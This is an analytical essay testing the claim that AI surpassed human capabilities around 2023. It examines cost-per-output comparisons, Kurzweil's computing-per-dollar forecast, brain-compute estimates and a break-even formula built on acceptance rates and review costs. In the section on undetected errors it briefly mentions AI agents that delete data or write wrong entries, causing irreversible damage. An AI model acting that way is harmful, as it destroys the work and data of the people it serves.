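# Did AI surpass human capabilities around 2023? What cost-per-output comparisons show

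## The claim about 2023 and the argument behind it

Some people hold that artificial intelligence (AI), software that does work people do with their minds, passed human capabilities around 2023. Their usual evidence is a comparison of costs. By that year a computer could write a page of text or draw a picture for a few cents or less, while a person charged dollars for the same job. Few people dispute that the machines were cheap, but it is much less clear what their low cost shows about capability, because a machine can cost far less than a person and still be worse at most of what people can do.

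AI systems could do several kinds of work in 2023. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a passage) that could answer questions, draft letters and write short computer programs. Text-to-image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew pictures from typed descriptions within seconds. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and biologists could look up its predictions in a free public database instead of starting with months of laboratory work.

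Much of the dispute about what this amounted to uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, describe as an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Within about a week, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), placing the claim in a long line of breathless predictions. Four faculty members at the University of California San Diego have since argued in a comment for the journal *Nature* that AGI has arrived, as Johnson reports for the university.

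### Three claims that share a date

Talk of 2023 as the turning point mixes up three claims, about hardware, about tests and about cost.

The oldest claim is about hardware. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, an essay from the early 2000s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain, measured in calculations per second. He called this capacity necessary but not sufficient for human levels of ability, since a machine also needs the right software.

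Stanford HAI's *The 2024 AI Index Report* (2024), a yearly survey of the field, supports the claim that AI outscored people on several benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), including some in image classification and English understanding. AI still trailed people on competition mathematics and planning.

The cost claim is that AI did the same work as a person for less money. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published an early version in November 2022. In *Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated*, Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) compared a tenth of a cent of computing with $10 for an hour of an artist's time, a low estimate that favours the artist. A slide from another investment firm, ARK Invest, titled *Text-To-Image Models Are Reinventing Graphic Design*, also compared quality and presented image models as rivalling professional designers, in seconds and for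 pennies. For text, DeepLearning.AI's article *Doing Business With Chatbots* estimated that generating enough to keep a reader busy for an hour cost about eight cents.

Any one of these claims could be true while the other two are false. A $1,000 computer as fast as a brain can't do anything without a program. A program can beat people on a test but cost more to run than the people would, and *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) points out that standard accuracy scores leave out cost. A machine can also do one job for almost nothing and still do poorly on tests of anything else. People argue from the cost claim when they count words or pictures per dollar, and it has a few terms of its own.

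### The words in a cost comparison

An *output unit* is whatever the comparison counts and prices for both humans and AI, such as a word, an image, a protein structure, or a finished task. For text, AI output is counted in *tokens*, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word page is about 1,000 tokens.

The *list price* is what a provider charges per token or per image. The *inference cost* is the cost of running the trained model once, excluding training. The two can differ widely. In August 2022 OpenAI charged about three cents for an image from its generator DALL·E 2, while *OpenAI’s DALL·E 2 Model Has Profound Implications* (Fitzgerald, 2022) reports an ARK Invest estimate that the computing for each image cost about half a cent. A company can also charge less than its cost to win customers. List prices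 also change quickly for reasons unrelated to how well people do the same work. OpenAI cut its per-token prices by nearly 90 percent between March 2023 and November 2024, according to *Prices Tumble*, another DeepLearning.AI article, which attributes the cuts partly to a price war.

The *acceptance rate* is the share of the AI's outputs that a competent reviewer would use as delivered. Appenzeller and colleagues describe a user who types a description and picks one image from a dozen suggestions in under a minute. If the other eleven are useless, the acceptance rate is one in twelve, and the usable image takes twelve runs of the model, which cost 1.2 cents. The user's time spent choosing adds as much as 17 cents, at the same $10 an hour that Appenzeller and colleagues allow the artist. The AI's image then costs about 18 cents in total, which makes it about 55 times cheaper than the artist's.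 The article's headline figure was four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000, and nearly all of the difference comes from the cost of the user's time.

The *human baseline* is the particular people the AI is compared with, including their skill, pay, tools and time. *Doing Business With Chatbots* compares its eight cents with a $15 minimum wage and also with the roughly $5 an hour that workers on Amazon's online task marketplace might accept. Switching between those two wages changes the ratio threefold, even before considering the quality of the work, and using a professional's fee would change it much more.

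### The argument in four premises

Few people who make the cost claim write out the steps between "cheaper" and "more capable". Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. The AI and the person produce the same kind of output.
2. The AI's output is at least as good.
3. It costs much less once everything is counted.
4. This holds over most of what people can do.

Therefore AI had surpassed human capabilities.

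Premise 1 is often less trivial than it sounds. A programmer delivers a working program, but a code model of 2022 produced snippets that somebody had to check, and Appenzeller and colleagues thought checking took nearly as much effort as writing the code. Predicting a protein's shape also differs from measuring it in a laboratory, even when the results agree. "What a fair cost comparison has to count" covers the choice of unit, and "Protein-structure tools" covers the case where the mismatch matters most.

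Advocates of the cost claim disagree about premise 2. ARK's slide puts image models level with professionals. Appenzeller and colleagues say they are not arguing that computers are better than humans one for one; they think computers win on scale. That is a good business argument, but it gives up the premise that a verdict about capability needs most. *Human-Level AI* (2014), by the research group AI Impacts, describes an AI that replaces every hairdresser in society and gives slightly worse haircuts for much less money. Buyers may well prefer the cheaper haircut, but if their preference were enough to make a machine human-level, many existing machines would already qualify, and AI Impacts says that this is not what anyone means. The sections on language models, image generators, protein-structure tools and whole tasks cover the evidence on quality for each kind of output.

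Premise 3 depends on the words "once everything is counted". The price of a single output leaves out failed attempts, the reviewer's time and the number of outputs the buyer ends up needing. *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, from the Swiss business school IMD, gives the example of Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers took up a coding tool, while the price of any fixed level of AI ability was falling fast. That spending could still have been good value if the engineers got enough done. "What a fair cost comparison has to count" covers what belongs in the total, and "Is AI getting cheaper relative to people?" covers how the total changes over time.

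The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which people who argue from cost tend to leave unstated. It requires the first three premises to hold for the same tasks, and those tasks to make up most of what people can do. A long list of things that AI does well and another of things that it does cheaply would not be enough. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a similar condition when it defines AGI by both the versatility and the proficiency of a well-educated adult. It is also unclear whether anyone can check such a condition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The section "From cheap output to a verdict on human-level ability" tests this premise and the step from all four premises to the conclusion.

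That step is odd even if everything before it is true. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that is human-level *at any cost* from AI that is human-level *at human cost*. A system that could do everything a person can do, for ten billion dollars a year, would fail premise 3 but would still have matched human capabilities in the plain sense of the words. In that sense, cost is irrelevant to the conclusion. Cost does matter if the question is whether machines could replace people at work. AI Impacts quotes a definition of this second kind from large surveys of AI researchers in 2016 and 2022, which asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". That is close to premises 2, 3 and 4 combined, except that it requires "every" task where the argument above requires only "most". So somebody who says that AI surpassed people in 2023 because it was cheaper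 is using the labour-market meaning, perhaps without noticing, and that meaning still requires AI to do a broad range of tasks.

### The pocket calculator

Premises 1 to 3 do not imply the conclusion, since the pocket calculator satisfied all of them decades ago.

Pocket calculators went on sale in the early 1970s. According to *Smaller, Smarter, Cheaper Calculators*, from the hobby site RF Cafe, the first American-made one sold for about $240 around the start of 1972, and by December 1974 a basic calculator cost $16.95. In between, Texas Instruments released a model at $119.95, which the Computer History Museum's *Datamath 2500 calculator, TI, 1972* calls a new low price point for September 1972. For many users the calculator is now a free phone app, as *Pocket Calculator*, from the History of Science Museum, Oxford, notes.

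Premise 1 holds better for a calculator than for any language model, since a correct sum is the same whoever works it out. Premise 2 also holds, because a working calculator stays accurate throughout a long column of figures, and the remaining errors are mostly typing mistakes. Premise 3 holds by a much larger margin than it does for image generators. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), uses as its unit the speed of a person calculating by hand, roughly someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. In 2006 dollars, a million seconds of this work (about 278 hours) cost about $458 by hand. The same amount of calculation cost about six hundredths of a cent on the typical computing device of the 1970s, some 770,000 times less.

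That number is open to the same doubts as the ones about AI. The typical 1970s device in Nordhaus's data is the median of all kinds of computers, so it is only a rough guide to what a pocket calculator could do. The human baseline of $458 for 278 hours comes to about $1.65 an hour, which is low because Nordhaus starts his series in 1850. Measured in hours of labour at each period's wages, the fall in cost is closer to seven million-fold. An office would have seen a much smaller gain than either figure, because somebody still had to press the keys. In a 1909 comparison by Burroughs, which made adding machines and had a reason to favour them, a clerk paid eight dollars a week took nine minutes to list and add a column by hand and a minute and a half with the machine, a six-fold gain. The best humans also stayed competitive for a while. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the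 best electric calculator operator the US Army had in Japan, four events to one.

Even after these corrections, people could not compete with calculators on the cost of arithmetic by the mid-1970s. A device that cost less than $17 did arithmetic faster and more accurately than nearly anybody, for next to nothing per sum, yet hardly anyone concluded that machines had surpassed human capabilities. At least some people had counted arithmetic as thinking. According to a talk abstract from the University of Pennsylvania, the nineteenth-century mathematician Frederick Barnard regarded it as "toil of pure intelligence". But the calculator did not satisfy premise 4. Morris and colleagues, who rank systems by both how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, put calculator software at Level 0, "No AI". AlphaFold does something far harder and gets their highest performance rating,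 but *Researchers Propose a Taxonomy for Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a summary of their work, adds that it performs at that level in only one task.

Unlike a calculator, GPT-4 could handle a poem, a tax question or a bug in a program, and this breadth is what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had in mind. But they also concede that the models of 2023 make simple arithmetic mistakes, so for arithmetic a cheap calculator from 1974 was still the better buy. Machines acquire different skills at very different times. In *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, Grace (2015) argued that by the time an AI had the full set of human skills, it would already be far better than people at some of them, such as arithmetic. We should therefore expect AI to be far ahead of people at one skill, or a dozen, long before it catches up on the rest.

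Morris and colleagues accept that breadth is essential but argue that it must come with performance. A model that can attempt mathematics but is not reliably correct does not yet meet that standard. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) for some tasks, such as short essays and simple code, and "Emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) for most others. They call these ratings approximate because no standard set of tasks existed to confirm them.

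## Computing power per dollar: the forecast that named 2023

The hardware claim is the easiest of the three to check because Kurzweil made it 22 years ahead and gave numbers. His January 2001 essay predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of a human brain in 2023, that one cent would buy the same capacity around 2037, and that $1,000 would match the whole human race by about 2049. Checking the 2023 date requires knowing how much computing a brain does and how much computing $1,000 buys. The price of computing is fairly easy to look up, but the figure for the brain is a guess, and most of the answer depends on it.

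### How Kurzweil arrived at the date

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron, and assuming that each connection performs 200 calculations per second. The result is 2×10^16, or 20 million billion, calculations per second. He called this figure conservatively high and argued that even an error of several factors of ten would move his forecast date by only a few years.

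For the price of computing, he plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year. Since the doubling time was itself shrinking, he fitted a curve that grows faster than an ordinary exponential:

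calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 2000 the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, which gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The exponent reaches 16 in 2023, and the curve passes 2×10^16 before the end of that year. By then, computing power per dollar on the curve doubles every 11 months. Kurzweil expected this because better computers help engineers design still better ones, while the world spends more on computing each year.

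Kurzweil wasn't consistent about the date. The same essay also has personal computers matching the brain by around 2020. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, gave 2019 for a $4,000 machine. A later timeline of his, printed in Computerwoche, has $1,000 buying 10^16 calculations per second in 2020. But according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), his 2005 book expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s, far below the 2001 curve for those years. So 2023 was one of several dates he gave, and among the later ones for matching a single brain.

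### The graphics cards on sale

Graphics cards are the natural hardware to test because they do the kind of arithmetic neural networks need and anybody can buy one. The fastest consumer card of 2023, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, launched at $1,599 and had a peak speed of 82.6 trillion operations per second. That is about 52 trillion operations per second for $1,000, or roughly 1/390 of Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain.

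Adjusting for inflation or choosing a better-value card narrows the gap but comes nowhere near closing it. A 2001 dollar bought about as much as $1.72 did in 2023, which cuts the shortfall to a factor of about 225. Without that adjustment, AMD's Radeon RX 7600, at $269, cuts it to about 250. Two other corrections would widen the gap, since the rest of the computer adds to the price and real programs rarely reach the card's peak speed.

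Waiting three years did not help much either. Nvidia's RTX 5090, on sale in 2026, launched at $1,999 with a peak speed of 104.8 trillion operations per second. That is again 5.2×10^13 operations per second for $1,000, because the price rose by as much as the speed. Shops have often charged well above the launch price.

Kurzweil's curve failed because the doubling time stopped shrinking. AI Impacts found that, near the top of the range it studied, computing power per dollar was doubling only every 3.7 years up to early 2017. Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports a faster doubling, about every sixteen months, and says that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. But his 2001 curve predicted that it would buy about 220,000 times as much by 2023.

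His figures also depend on some unusual hardware. He told Science Friday, a radio programme, that the latest point on his chart stood at 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, and in Bessemer Venture Partners' interview *AI escape velocity* he attributed a nearly identical figure to a Google computer. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of the book, points out that the chart's last points are Google's specialised AI chips, which customers can lease but not own, so somebody had to convert a rental price into a purchase price. Taken at face value, 135 billion per dollar is 1.35×10^14 for $1,000, about 150 times short of the 2001 target. In a 2024 TED talk transcribed by The Singju Post, he added a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, which would still be 40 times short.

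### How far the answer moves

All of these shortfalls use Kurzweil's 2001 brain estimate, which he no longer uses. The blogger's review notes that he put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second in 2005 and at 10^14 in the 2024 book. By the 2024 estimate, the forecast came true in 2023, since $1,000 buys 1.35×10^14 calculations per second in his chart. On *Science Friday* he spoke of needing even less, "about a trillion calculations per second", which would cost about $7 at his price of computing.

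The 10^14 estimate is defensible. The 200 calculations per second that Kurzweil allowed each connection is high, because neurons fire much less often than that on average. If each of the brain's 100 trillion connections handles about one signal per second, and each signal counts as one operation, the total is 10^14. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached the same number in 1998, expressed as 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*. So the revision may well be an improvement, but it leaves the forecast either right or wrong by a factor of 150, depending on which of Kurzweil's books supplies the brain estimate. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010) argued that most of his predictions had so many loopholes that they were nearly unfalsifiable. This one looks more precise than most, but the choice of brain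 estimate is also a loophole.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most careful attempt at an estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce what it does. Another scales up from a part of the brain that existing software can already imitate, such as the retina. A third uses the brain's energy budget and the physics of computation to set an upper limit. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough, given the right software, and found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. He put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 percent. He also cautioned against relying heavily on these numbers, since neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

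A computer can also do more operations per second when it represents each number with 16 or 8 binary digits (bits) instead of 32. Neural networks tolerate the lower precision well, so many AI systems use it. The RTX 4090's peak speed rises to about 330 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 660 trillion at 8 bits. The table shows the cost, at the launch price, of enough RTX 4090s to match one brain's computing power.

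| Brain estimate (operations per second) | At 32 bits | At 16 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17, top of Carlsmith's plausible range | $1,900,000 | $480,000 | $240,000 |
| 2×10^16, Kurzweil in 2001 | $390,000 | $97,000 | $48,000 |
| 10^15, Carlsmith's central figure | $19,000 | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| 10^14, Kurzweil in 2024 | $1,900 | $480 | $240 |
| 10^13, bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range | $190 | $48 | $24 |

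The answers range from $24 to $1.9 million for the same card in the same year. The RTX 5090 gives nearly the same table. Kurzweil's claim that a wrong brain estimate moves the date only slightly also assumed yearly doubling, under which a hundredfold error moves the date by six to seven years. At the rate AI Impacts measured, the same error moves it by about 25 years.

Renting also complicates the comparison, because Kurzweil's $1,000 is the price of a machine that the buyer keeps. If an RTX 4090 rents for 50 cents an hour, a round figure for illustration, $1,000 pays for 2,000 hours on one card or one hour on 2,000 cards. Those 2,000 cards provide eight times the computing power of Kurzweil's 2001 estimate for the brain. The same money would rent enough cards to match that estimate for about eight hours, or to match Carlsmith's central estimate for about a week. Whether $1,000 "buys a brain"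 depends on how long the buyer wants it, and the forecast doesn't specify a duration.

### Why the check settles little

Even if we knew the right estimate of the brain's computing power, and $1,000 had bought exactly that much in 2023, this would tell us very little about whether AI had matched people, because operations per second are an input, not a measure of what AI can do. Kurzweil conceded in 2001 that hardware is not sufficient, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called the question of whether the software would exist "more controversial" than the hardware. He expected the software later, around 2029, and has kept that date. After GPT-4's release, he described the model as one of several encouraging steps towards general intelligence. Citing his forecast to show that AI passed people in 2023 therefore goes further than he does.

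His argument that the software would arrive on time was also weaker than his argument about hardware. He argued that scientists' understanding of the brain was growing exponentially and that engineers could copy its design. AI Impacts notes that he never compared the speed of this progress with the hardware trend or measured it in years. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training it on text, without copying a scanned brain.

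GPT-4 also did not need a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain. OpenAI ran it in data centres and sold the output for a few cents a page, so customers did not need a machine that could run it. Simulating a brain also takes memory, which a card's speed does not measure. Carlsmith mentions that when the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he could not store the strengths of all its connections, which would have taken 10,000 terabytes, and had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, about 400,000 times less.

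Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so hardware that matched the brain would not have produced GPT-4 either. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses about 10^10 operations to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, but a common outside estimate is around 2×10^25 operations. A machine running at 2×10^16 operations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for the human brain, would have needed about 30 years to perform that many.

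Kurzweil is right that cheap computing mattered. In his 2024 book he recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1964. Rosenblatt had built an early neural network with a single layer and believed that adding layers would fix its failures, but computers were far too slow to make networks with many layers practical. Kurzweil calculates that between 1969 and 2016 a dollar came to buy 2.8 billion times as much computing, and he credits this increase for the success of neural networks since. This is good evidence that hardware is necessary. But cheaper computing made possible a small number of very expensive training runs, and the computing power of a $1,000 machine is a poor guide to when a company will be able to afford one of those.

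### Human-level work for $25 an hour

The hourly cost of running an AI that can do a person's work is a more useful measure than what $1,000 buys. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, put the chance of getting this cost below $25 an hour by 2043 at 16 percent. That estimate assumes that researchers have already found the algorithms for such an AI (60 percent likely, according to the paper) and a way for it to learn faster than people do (40 percent).

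They estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. At the illustrative rent of 50 cents an hour per card, that much computing would have cost between $600,000 and $6 million an hour in 2023. This agrees with their estimate that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about two orders of magnitude within 15 years, partly because chips are nearing physical limits on energy efficiency. To close the remaining gap of three orders of magnitude, an AI would have to work with about a thousandth of the computing they ascribe to the brain. They thought this possible but unlikely, and put an 80 percent chance on the requirement being within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that an AI needs a thousandth or less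 is about 17 percent, close to their estimate of 16 percent.

Almost all of the pessimism comes from their high estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 is below even their 80 percent range, and twelve RTX 4090s would supply it for about $6 an hour. If the same bell curve were centred on 10^15, with their two orders of magnitude of hardware progress unchanged, the 16 percent would become about 80 percent. Their doubts about algorithms, learning, robots, chip production, regulation and war would remain. They multiplied ten such probabilities to get 0.4 percent for the whole forecast.

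They admitted that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to produce low odds. But their target was also well beyond anything on sale in 2023. The AI had to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and they said that "cheap but uneven AGI" would not qualify.

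## What a fair cost comparison has to count

The hourly cost of running an AI, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wanted below $25, leaves out failed attempts, review and repair, so it understates the cost of finished work. A short formula can include these costs, which in most realistic cases matter much more than the price of the AI.

### The cost of an accepted output

Let H be the cost of having a person do the task, C the cost of one AI attempt, R the cost of reviewing that attempt, and p the acceptance rate.

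The simplest way to use the AI is to ask it once, review the result, and have a person do the task from scratch if the reviewer rejects it. Every task then costs C + R, and a fraction 1 − p of tasks also costs H:

cost with human repair = C + R + (1 − p)H

The alternative is to keep asking until the reviewer accepts something. If every attempt has the same chance of success whatever happened before, this takes 1/p attempts on average, and each one costs C + R:

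cost with retries = (C + R) / p

The AI is worth using when the cost is below H. In the repair formula, an H on each side cancels. In the retry formula, both sides can be multiplied by p. Either way the condition is the same:

C + R < pH

So generating and checking an attempt must cost less than the human work it saves on average. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models against experts on professional tasks, uses the repair formula in its cost analysis, with the model's win rate against the experts in place of p. The win rate probably understates p, since a draft can be worse than an expert's and still be usable.

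Suppose that a person charges $100 for a task, an AI attempt costs $1, and a review costs $25.

| Acceptance rate | One attempt, then human repair | Retries until accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $106 | $130 |
| 26% | $100 | $100 |
| 30% | $96 | $87 |
| 50% | $76 | $52 |
| 80% | $46 | $33 |
| 100% | $26 | $26 |

At an acceptance rate of 20 percent, the AI costs more than the person by either route, even though its price is a hundredth of the person's. The break-even rate is 26 percent. Acceptance rates near these are realistic for hard work. On the professional spreadsheet tasks in *GDP.xlsx* (2026), the best of 20 model configurations passed 38.3 percent of its attempts, and the median passed 19.3 percent.

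Nearly all of the cost is the review, so making the AI free would lower the break-even rate only from 26 percent to 25. Review also limits how much a better AI could save. Even a flawless AI would cost $26 a task as long as somebody checked its work, so the gain would be less than fourfold, not the hundredfold you would expect from the price of an attempt alone. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) finds a similar limit in GDPval's data. Review there took 27 percent as long as the expert took to do the task, so even an instant model could make the work no more than about 3.7 times faster. OpenAI's announcement gave a figure of 100 times, which counted only the model's time.

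### Where the formula is too simple

The repair formula assumes the person starts again after every rejection. Fixing the draft is often quicker, and if it takes half as long as doing the task, the cost at a 30 percent acceptance rate drops from $96 to $61. Fixing can also take longer than starting over, for instance when the error is hard to find. According to *Counting the Bandages*, the speed-up from a single GPT-5 attempt ranges from 1.12 to 3.56 times depending on this assumption alone.

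The cost of an attempt, C, also includes more than the price of the answer's tokens. Much AI work now runs on agents, which are language models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In their survey of research on agent costs, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) point out that a coding agent resends its history to the model with each request, so the final answer accounts for only a small fraction of the tokens. Tool calls add more, and the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on repeated runs of the same task. A buyer who estimates C from the length of the finished work will therefore be far off.

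Retrying only works if a task the AI has just failed is no harder for it than any other. Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, an article with Damian Saccocio, notes that an AI with a two-thirds success rate may handle some tasks well every time and others poorly, or it may succeed at any given task only some of the time.

In the worked example, suppose the acceptance rate is 30 percent and the firm allows two attempts before it calls in the person. If the attempts are independent, the average cost is $93. If the AI always succeeds on three tasks in ten and always fails on the other seven, a second attempt never helps and the average cost is $114. But in that case, a firm that learned which three tasks the AI could do could send it only those and give the rest to the person. Its average cost, including review of the AI's work, would be $78, which is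 less than with unlimited independent retries.

### Errors that nobody notices

Both formulas also assume that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If one draft in a hundred passes review with an error that later costs $500, the average cost of a task with human repair rises by $5, from $96 to $101, and the AI is no longer worth using. Retrying becomes even more expensive. At a 30 percent acceptance rate, the firm goes through more than three drafts per task, and the reviewer could miss an error in any of them. About 3.3 percent of tasks end with a hidden error, which raises the average cost from $87 to $103.

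People make unnoticed errors too, and a fair comparison has to include the cost of those errors, because counting only one side's mistakes can easily give the wrong result. If 1 percent of the person's own work contains the same $500 error, H rises to $105. The repair route then costs $104.50, because the person also makes errors in the seven tasks in ten that they redo. The AI is cheaper again, by fifty cents.

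Skipping the review removes the largest cost but lets unusable drafts go out unchecked. If each of those drafts costs $500, skipping the review saves money only when the acceptance rate is above about 94 percent. The $500 is an invented figure, and for some work it would be far too low. Liu and Li mention agents that delete data or write wrong entries, which takes very few tokens and can do irreversible damage. Thompson describes the step from "usually right" to "reliably right" as often the most expensive one, and it is also the step that would let a firm stop paying reviewers.

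### Fixed costs and the bakery

The costs so far recur with every task. A firm may also have to pay a one-time cost, F, to adapt the AI to its own products or connect it to its own systems. Spread over N tasks, this adds F/N to each. If set-up costs $10,000, the retry route in the worked example, which saves about $13 a task, would need 750 tasks to recover that cost. The repair route, which saves $4 a task, would need 2,500.

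MIT FutureTech, the research group Thompson directs, has studied how much this matters for computer vision, or AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) searched the US Labor Department's database of job duties by hand and selected 414 tasks that a vision system might do, such as inspecting products for defects. They asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a worker had to be, and got an average of nine answers per task. They used the answers to estimate the cost of tailoring an existing vision model to the required accuracy and running it for five years, then compared this with what firms of each size paid people for the same work.

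The study uses wages from 2022 and a cloud computing price from April 2023, so its result applies to almost exactly the time when AI is supposed to have overtaken people. Only 23 percent of the pay for vision tasks was worth automating. The study assumes a system as accurate as an acceptable worker, so poor performance does not explain the result. Running the system was also cheap. By the study's figures, an hour of computing cost 34 cents and was enough to classify about 50 million images, or less than a millionth of a cent per image. A comparison of cost per output would have heavily favored the machine, even though people were still cheaper for tasks that made up 77 percent of the pay.

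Svanberg and colleagues allowed $1,765,000 for the engineering to build the system and $242,840 a year for maintenance, with data and computing on top. They give the example of a small bakery with five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6 percent of a baker's duties, so a camera that took over this job would save about $14,000 a year. Over five years, at the study's 5 percent discount rate, that is worth about $65,000, against about $2.9 million for engineering and maintenance. The bakery would need roughly 220 bakers to break even, a number an industrial bakery may well exceed. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, calls this break-even point the minimum viable scale.

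The reliability of the 23 percent estimate depends mainly on the $1,765,000 figure, which Svanberg and colleagues apply to every task. It comes from a single case study of a system that forecast demand and did not process images. When they changed any one cost assumption within a plausible range, the share rose to at most 33 percent. With free data, free computing and a small team that builds the system for $165,000, it rose to 49 percent, and about half of the pay still went to work too scattered among firms to be worth automating. They also had to extrapolate costs for the roughly 40 percent of tasks that need more than 95 percent accuracy, because their data stopped there.

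Sharing the system made a bigger difference than any of these changes. If one system could do a given task for the whole US economy, tasks that account for 88 percent of the pay would be worth automating at the same prices and with the same technology. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that such sharing would happen quickly, because a system that reads X-rays for broken bones may not work on ultrasound scans, and someone would have to persuade thousands of firms to buy a shared system.

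Language models are already shared in this way. Anybody can buy tokens from a general-purpose model without building anything, and Thompson accepts that this lowers the barrier. The 23 percent figure therefore doesn't apply to chatbots, but a fair comparison still has to count the cost of customisation where a task requires it, for example when the model has to know a company's own products.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), the group's follow-up, drops the assumption that a firm must automate a task completely or not at all. In its model, a firm chooses how accurate a system to buy and keeps people for whatever the system can't do. Accuracy gets disproportionately expensive near the top, so the cheapest choice is often a mediocre system with people behind it. Li and colleagues estimate that about 11 percent of vision work, measured by pay,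 is worth automating for a single firm, and most of that is partial automation. In the formula, p is something a firm can buy more of, and it often makes sense to stop well short of 100 percent.

### What a person costs

The comparison also needs a value for H. Wages are the easiest figure to find, but they understate the cost of a worker because employers also pay for benefits and payroll taxes. Svanberg and colleagues divide wages by 0.69, a ratio from US labour statistics, which raises the cost of a worker by about 45 percent. Their bakery example is ambiguous about whether the $48,000 includes benefits, since the paper describes it as salary and the Brookings summary describes it as compensation. If it is salary, the yearly saving is nearer $21,000 than $14,000.

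A freelance fee is usually higher still, because it has to cover the freelancer's equipment and the time between jobs. Some tasks have no obvious market price. *Cost-of-Pass*, which compares models with experts on test problems, has to estimate the qualifications a problem requires, the hourly pay of someone who has them and the time that person would need. Where it lacks direct evidence, it uses substitutes such as private tutors' rates and the time limits of mathematics contests.

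These choices have a large effect on a simple ratio of H to C. They have less effect on the break-even acceptance rate, because the reviewer is a person too. If pay halves for both the worker and the reviewer in the worked example, H falls to $50 and R to $12.50, and the break-even rate moves only from 26 percent to 27. Pay nearly cancels out, so the rate depends mostly on how long a review takes compared with the task. But if only the worker's pay halves, as could happen when the AI would replace a worker in a low-wage country and the reviewer is in a high-wage one, the break-even rate doubles to 52 percent. The same AI can therefore save money in one place and lose it in another. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) allows for this by rating each task separately for each country, and it counts a task as exposed to automation only if the technology can do it at an effective cost.

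Idle time can raise or lower H. An employer who pays for 40 hours and gets 30 hours of useful work pays a third more per useful hour than the payroll shows. But if an AI saves a salaried employee an hour and the employee has nothing else to do, the employer saves nothing, so H is close to zero until the firm finds other work for that hour or employs fewer people. A client who uses an AI instead of a freelancer saves the whole fee immediately.

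### Carbon emissions per page

The human side can decide the whole result, and a comparison of carbon emissions shows this most clearly. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, calculated that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. (They count other greenhouse gases as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide.)

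For AI, they estimated about 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query. Most of this, 1.84 grams, is the query's share of training the model, assuming OpenAI retrained it every month and answered 10 million queries a day. They used the same 2.2 grams for an image from DALL·E 2.

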